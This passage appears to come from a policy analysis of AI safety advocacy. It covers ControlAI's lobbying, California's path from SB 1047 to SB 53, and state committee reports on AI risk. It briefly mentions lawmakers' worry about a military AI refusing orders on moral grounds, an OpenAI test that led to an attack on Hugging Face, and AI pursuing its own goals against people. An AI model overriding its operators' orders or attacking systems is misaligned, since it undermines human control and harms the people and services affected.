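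The campaign has grown since. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the group reported 125 British signatories by 5 May 2026, fewer than one in ten members of the legislatures it approached. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) also credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, at which ControlAI staff testified. In the United States, ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, and more than 195,000 messages from constituents. The messages may be a sensible addition, since Camp and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found some evidence that calls from constituents influenced state legislators, while calls from an interest group had no effect.

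ControlAI reported all of these totals itself. The signatures and debates are easy to verify, but it is harder to verify that ControlAI caused them, because politicians had other reasons to take an interest. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, described in Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), members worried about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data, about AI-made pornography of real people, and about a military system that might refuse an order on moral grounds. By September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* linked the new attention in Congress to attacks by AI systems. Senator Josh Hawley had sent 16 questions about an OpenAI test that led to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence,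 which is close to what ControlAI wants. ControlAI's briefings may have contributed to that plan, or the attack alone may have prompted it.

Published accounts are also more likely to come from people who think their efforts succeeded. Wasil and García Martínez report awkward questions and things they would do differently, but someone who sent 500 emails and got no replies has little reason to write about it. Camp and colleagues published four failures, but they were testing other people's lobbying rather than their own.

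### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California is a rare case where expert advice can be compared with the law that followed. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models written by Senator Scott Wiener and officially sponsored by the Center for AI Safety's political arm, among others. Researchers campaigned on both sides, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in favour and Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng against.

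Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He called for more evidence and objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people use them. He then asked Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and set out principles without endorsing or opposing any bill.

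Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, which at first covered little more than whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, weeks after the report, he added duties to disclose safety practices and report incidents, and said he was following the group's advice. Newsom signed the bill that September.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group's advice | SB 53 (law) | Does SB 53 match the advice? |
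|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Publish a safety protocol | Disclose safety practices and testing | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Yes |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Set up a reporting system | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Protection | Protection | Protection and an anonymous channel in large companies | Yes |
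| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | Independent assessment, and legal protection for outside testers | Disclose any use of outside assessors | Only in part |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Don't rely on computing power alone | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | In part |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable; ability to shut down | No such recommendation | No such rule | Yes, by omission |

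The close match may not show that expert advice worked, because all three of the provisions that match fully were already in SB 1047 in some form. The legislature had voted for disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection before the working group existed. The new bill's main change was to drop the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the audits. After the veto, Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and he might well have dropped these provisions even without a report. By then, leading companies had also promised to publish safety frameworks, which made a legal duty to do so easier to accept.

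The timing of the July amendments is the best evidence that the report had some effect. The report probably helped Wiener choose a package and gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a bill related to one he had rejected. Both men also had an interest in crediting the experts, because this made the law look like the product of science rather than bargaining.

The law follows the group's advice less closely where that advice would have burdened companies more. The group recommended legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, but SB 53 contains none. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote.

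The California case also shows how misleading a list of successes can be. A count of enacted laws would include SB 53 but leave out SB 1047, which was vetoed after the safety community had put a great deal of work into it. Vetoes are public, but there may be no record of when an adviser persuades an official to drop a clause, or tries and fails.

### What state committees wrote about AI's risks

Other states have set up committees to study AI, and their reports show which concerns raised by researchers had reached officials. *Regulating AI* found committees in 31 states and analysed the 18 that had published a report, mostly in 2023 and 2024. It compared the risks mentioned in those reports with those in 65 research documents on AI risk. It treated these documents as representing human-computer interaction research and related fields, although they also cover AI ethics and technology governance.

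| Risk | Research documents that mention it | Committee reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| System works worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 48% | 0% |

The paper's text gives 13 per cent for cyberattacks and weapons, but this can't be right, since no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13 per cent. The table gives 16 per cent, which fits three reports.

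On these figures, the AI ethics community's concerns had reached state officials, but the AI safety community's central concern had not. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the research documents are catalogues of risks and so list more of them than a committee report that may be five pages long. Each committee also had its own remit, and ten of the 18 were interested in using AI to improve government services. The Californian document in the sample is a 2023 report on generative AI, not the later one by Newsom's working group.

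The reports can't show why a risk is missing. Perhaps nobody told the committees about AI systems that pursue their own goals, or the committees heard about this risk and were unconvinced. Their choice of advisers may have affected which risks they included. Of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and 3 from civic groups. Overall, the reports covered benefits in more depth than risks, and they mentioned no risks from AI in agriculture.

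Many of the recommendations were also vague. Several committees called for more study or further committees, and Vermont's advised against new regulation specific to AI. *Regulating AI* cites research showing that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. But states already worried about AI are more likely to do both, so the committees may not have caused the laws.
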